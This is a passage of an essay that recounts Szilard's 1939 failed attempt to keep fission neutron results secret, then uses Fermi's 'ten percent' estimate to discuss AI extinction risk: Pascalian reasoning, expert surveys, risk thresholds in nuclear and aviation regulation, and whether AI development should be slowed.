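They were still in Washington when they heard that the French had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the most important fact, the number of neutrons per fission, was still unpublished. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because Columbia could read the French results while withholding its own. Fermi was not persuaded, and they left the decision to Pegram, who took several weeks to make it.

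On 31 March Szilard's friend Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The submission date would protect an author's claim to be first, so authors had less to lose by keeping results secret, and each laboratory that joined would make the plan more effective. Blackett and another leading British physicist, John Cockcroft, promised support. A rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan. Even Bohr, who doubted that it would work, drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

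That left the French. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to such an agreement. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written. A confused American news release also made it look as if the Washington group had already announced their result. Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. Szilard explained the mistake and asked again, but Joliot answered that he was for publishing.

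Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish as well. According to Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration*, Rabi worried that Szilard's position at Columbia would become impossible because he was the only person in the group who wanted secrecy, so Rabi thought he should yield. Pegram also told Szilard that Rabi had been to Urbana, Illinois, and found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results. Rabi concluded that the secret was already out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

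If Szilard had this right, Rabi did not contradict what he had said in Fermi's office. He could believe both that ten percent was far too high to ignore and that secrecy had stopped working as a precaution. He was mistaken about Goldhaber, but he was right to ask how much of the risk secrecy would remove.

The Columbia papers appeared in the *Physical Review* on 15 April. (Byers writes that Szilard had prevailed on secrecy in the early days, but those papers show that he had not.)

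### Would secrecy have worked?

The case for openness was serious. Physicists find mistakes by letting other people check their work, and many thought secrecy would corrupt science as well as slow it down. Young physicists stood to lose the most from secrecy because they had not yet built reputations. Szilard came to accept this, and later suggested that the government pay them extra for papers they held back. Bohr, Fermi and the French also doubted secrecy would achieve much. The Germans had discovered fission, they could do the same experiments, and manuscripts passed around four countries would probably reach them anyway.

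They seem to have been too pessimistic about that. Fermi and Joliot both assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing to find the neutrons, but Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, which took ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. On 22 April the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Britain also began official research, and perhaps the Soviet Union did too. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" but "failed disastrously".

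"Disastrously" is too strong, since Germany never built a bomb. Publication also alerted the British, and in the autumn of 1941 Oliphant gave American physicists the British argument that a bomb was possible. The Allies might still have had this help under Szilard's plan, because he meant to share manuscripts with British laboratories. But the episode shows that secrecy can harm allies as well as enemies.

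American journals adopted something close to his plan in the summer of 1940, as France was falling. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier.

By then Columbia had already kept one important measurement secret. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could slow neutrons down in a reactor without wasting them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi "really lost his temper", but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. This secret was much easier to keep than the one in 1939, because only one laboratory had the number and nobody in Paris had to agree. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement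 and got it wrong, so they gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Fermi had defended open publication partly because it lets other scientists correct such mistakes. The secret hurt the Germans because nobody corrected theirs, and it also left the British thinking carbon was unpromising.

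## The exchange in arguments about AI risk and acceptable odds

Yudkowsky has retold the conversation in Fermi's office several times. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he concludes from it that Fermi should not have said a number as low as ten percent. He writes that the story doesn't show it is a good idea to go around multiplying ten percent probabilities by large impacts. He therefore doesn't take Rabi's reply as a justification for working on AI risk at long odds.

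### Yudkowsky on tiny probabilities

Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God, because even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs anything they give up on Earth. Reasoning is Pascalian if it relies on vast stakes to make up for a tiny probability. Yudkowsky rejects all such reasoning on practical grounds. He writes that anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is "almost certainly doomed ...". There are dozens of such chances, and someone who panics over each has no time left for the likelier ones. If one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding the fate of the world, he expects another to have a much bigger chance.

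In a reply under the post that appears to be his, Yudkowsky writes that he is usually fine with ignoring a one-time probability of 0.1 percent. He considers 10 percent "much too high to drop from a major strategic calculation", but would be uncomfortable building his life around it. If an asteroid had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would keep working on AI and scream about the asteroid on the side.

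The "half-rational" person in his title has corrected only one of two mistakes. The first is to argue a probability down, for example by listing every step that must go right and none of the alternative routes, or by classing Szilard with the cranks who think the world depends on them. The second is to multiply the tiny result by an enormous stake. Someone who makes both mistakes may still act, but a person who has corrected only the second would have argued ten percent down to 1 in 10,000, sensibly ignored a chance that small, and so ignored the bomb.

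### The 2025 retelling

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the story in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, they write that ten percent is not remote, but that a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking about even if we might die of it. They draw two lessons about foresight from the story, that a few people can sometimes see that a technology is possible before everyone else does, and that first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change, even for an expert like Fermi. They also credit Fermi for sitting down to have the argument.

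Their version departs from Szilard's account in several places. It goes from the idea Szilard had in London in 1933 to the talk with Rabi and Fermi as if one had led straight to the other, and leaves out the discovery of fission, which made the talk possible. It also has Fermi suggest that Szilard publish his idea for all to read, including "Germany and its new chancellor, Adolf Hitler". Hitler became chancellor in 1933, when Fermi was in Rome. The conversation took place six years later, and Fermi wanted to publish measurements rather than Szilard's idea.

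Yudkowsky and Soares write that after Rabi's retort, "Fermi reconsidered." Szilard's account of that day doesn't mention Fermi reconsidering. Fermi did offer to delay his paper about seven weeks later, but by then he had measured the neutrons himself, and he was deferring to the majority, which doesn't mean he was persuaded. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that Fermi lost the argument over publishing. He didn't lose it in 1939, since the Columbia papers came out that April, but he did lose the later argument over publishing work on carbon.

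These changes give the story a neater moral, in which a good argument changes an expert's mind before there is any evidence. In Szilard's account, the expert conceded after the measurement.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what physical argument Fermi could have had. They dismiss the suggestion that he was thinking of the Earth's failure to explode, because people can always find equally plausible-sounding arguments against something true. The warning is fair, but they judge Fermi's reasoning by the outcome. In 2013 Yudkowsky conceded that the estimate might have been justifiable, but the new version omits this.

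### Why ten percent is not Pascalian

Large stakes alone don't make an argument a Pascal's wager, though people who dismiss AI risk as one are usually objecting to the size of the stakes. The blog essay *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* points out that if people could ignore any risk below 50 percent, Russian roulette would be fine with enough chambers in the gun. It suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk above about 1 in 10,000 by calling it a Pascal's wager. Most people take precautions against much smaller risks. For example, airlines train pilots to land with one engine out, although a jet engine fails only roughly once in 400,000 flight hours.

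The complaint is stronger against some philosophers' argument that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else because trillions of people might otherwise live. That argument does rest on a speculative and enormous number. But the case for worrying about ten percent doesn't depend on those future people. About eight billion people are alive now, and a ten percent chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 800 million lives, around ten times the death toll of the Second World War.

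The same calculation at odds of 1 in 10,000 gives an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which is a lot to ignore. Yudkowsky's cut-off makes sense for one person who can work on only one or two problems and should choose the most likely danger. It makes much less sense for a government, which can watch for asteroids, inspect reactors and regulate AI at the same time.

Another objection is that any one person has almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe, so working on it is Pascalian even if the catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky answers that one extra dollar or researcher always makes a tiny difference to a large project. He would call the work Pascalian only if the project as a whole had a tiny chance of success.

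### Who gives ten percent now

The most quoted survey figure is from 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Other respondents got slightly different wordings, and the median was 5 percent for each of these except one, where it was 10, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least ten percent, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports.

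These answers predate three years of very fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer ones from a panel survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years, which is far worse than any war but much milder than extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

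| Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same, rapid progress | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same as in 2023 | between 40% and 60% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | The same as in 2023 | 10% |

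The Harvard figure, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), shows how much estimates depend on who is asked, since people who go to an event on extinction are already more worried than most. The last row comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which put the 2023 question to AI systems from 33 developers. The middle 90 percent of the systems answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the same share of the human researchers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk thinks the systems' answers probably reflect what people have written, including the surveys. Teller said ten percent was Fermi's stock figure for a miracle, and it has now become a stock figure for AI risk.

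Individuals' published estimates vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9, with Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25, and Yoshua Bengio at 20. They don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 percent, so his case for stopping AI doesn't depend on Rabi's reply. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent, Common Dreams reported. He added that "the risk from present models is low". His estimate is very close to what Rabi heard in 1939 from a scientist who was also working on the technology in question, a chance of about ten percent that we may die of it.

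### What odds do other industries allow?

Regulators of dangerous technologies often put a number on acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. American and European aviation rules require any single failure that would bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 account by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, would have stopped work if the chance of this had been above about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a similar number, the probability of losing control of a superhuman AI, and called it the Compton constant.

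| Event | Odds | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at one US reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year | Regulator's benchmark |
| A failure that would bring down an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Design requirement |
| Igniting the atmosphere | about 3 in a million, once | Compton's limit, according to Buck |
| AI kills everyone | above 1 in 10 in a decade, or about 1 in 100 a year | Hubinger's estimate, not a limit |

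Hubinger's figure is about a hundred times the annual limit for a reactor. This comparison is a little unfair, because the limit is for one plant and the United States has about 95. If they were all exactly at the limit, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would also be about 1 in 100 a year. Hubinger therefore gives human extinction about the same annual odds that American regulators tolerate, across the whole country, for an accident that may kill nobody. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core, and no one is known to have died from it.

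AI developers have not set a comparable limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which describes what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The 2025 versions base their requirements on what a model can do. For example, if a model can give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards. None of the three states what probability of catastrophe the company would accept, so a reader who asks, as Rabi did, what is meant by an acceptable risk will not find a number. Basing the rules on capabilities does have an advantage, because a company can test what a model can do but cannot measure the chance of extinction.

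Public polls don't establish an acceptable level of risk either, because they mostly measure opinions about the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five American polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. People who hold that view could still disagree about whether to accept a 1 percent risk or none.

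IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of people who work in US national security, came closer. It compared the chance of an AI catastrophe with the highest chance respondents would accept to keep America's lead in AI. For 61 percent, the risk had already reached or passed that level.

### How far the comparison with pneumonia goes

A doctor can base a ten percent estimate on earlier cases, but Fermi had none for his, and neither do people estimating the risk from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that people who answer surveys about AI risk analyze it carefully. He is probably right, since few people do that for a questionnaire.

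All the same, it is hard to get from "these numbers are guesses" to "the risk is negligible". Suppose you find LeCun nine times as credible as Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whom *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists at above 80 percent. Averaging the two with those weights gives

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. To get below 1 percent, you would have to give Hendrycks a weight of little more than one in a hundred. You may have good reasons for that, but "nobody knows" isn't one of them.

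Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, does offer reasons. Many forecasts of catastrophe depend on AI systems designing better AI systems, which in turn design still better ones. Klainerman, a mathematician, argues that improving parts of an AI under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself, and that those who predict an explosion have to explain how it would work. This repeats the dispute over Fermi's estimate, except that Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on the sceptics and Klainerman puts it on the people predicting an explosion. In 1939 an afternoon with a radium source went a long way towards settling the matter. Nobody has an equally quick and simple experiment for AI, but the companies may soon test the question by automating AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,171 employees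 of leading AI companies write that those companies believe they could be close to doing so.

Another difference is that AI has a large upside, while pneumonia has none. The employees' statement begins with the claim that AI could help create a dramatically better future. A risky operation is a better comparison than Rabi's, because many people would accept a ten percent chance of dying in surgery if they were likely to die without it.

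The threshold for taking a precaution depends partly on the benefits lost by taking it. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, delaying it by a year would lose 60 million lives, or 0.75 percent of the eight billion people alive. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10 percent, the year has to remove about a thirteenth of it, which careful work might achieve. If the risk is 1 percent, the year has to remove three quarters of it, which would be much harder. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the delay needs to remove only a tenth as much risk. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a delay.

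The benefits of AI weaken Rabi's reply but don't defeat it. They also make the probability of catastrophe matter more than it did for Szilard, because holding back a physics paper for a month meant giving up very little.

Rabi also didn't say what to do, and people who agree about the danger from AI disagree about this. Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models at a conference in November 2026. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). In a survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. But the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* write that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control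 the pace, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, much as one laboratory in Paris could undo Szilard's plan. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats the decision to start self-improving AI as a game between two parties who face the same choice. Suppose the first such system carries a ten percent risk of catastrophe, whoever builds it. Stopping removes almost none of that risk if your rival will go ahead whatever you do, but nearly all of it if your rival will stop when you do. The right decision therefore depends on how your rival will act, even though the probability is the same in both cases.

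Some people who work in AI make the nuclear comparison themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, likened a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordinating to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

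Yudkowsky raised the last difficulty when writing about Fermi. If everyone knows that a ten percent chance is enough to require action, someone who doesn't want to act can say the chance is one percent, or 1 in 10,000 if Rabi has an answer to one percent. Nobody could prove the estimate wrong. People who want action can also say thirty percent. A doctor has less room to do this, because a patient can look up the death rate.

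There is some evidence against the simplest form of this worry. Amodei and Hubinger have good reason to expect Rabi's reply, yet they give figures above ten percent while working at a company that builds the technology. Either they are being candid or they have found that a high number doesn't oblige them to stop. A regulator with a fixed limit would change that, because a company could then lose its product over a high estimate. Such a regulator would do better to collect estimates from people with nothing at stake and check their record on questions that resolve within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has some questions like this, such as how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2026. The national security survey is easier to manipulate, since respondents judged both the risk and the limit and could adjust either to get the answer they wanted.
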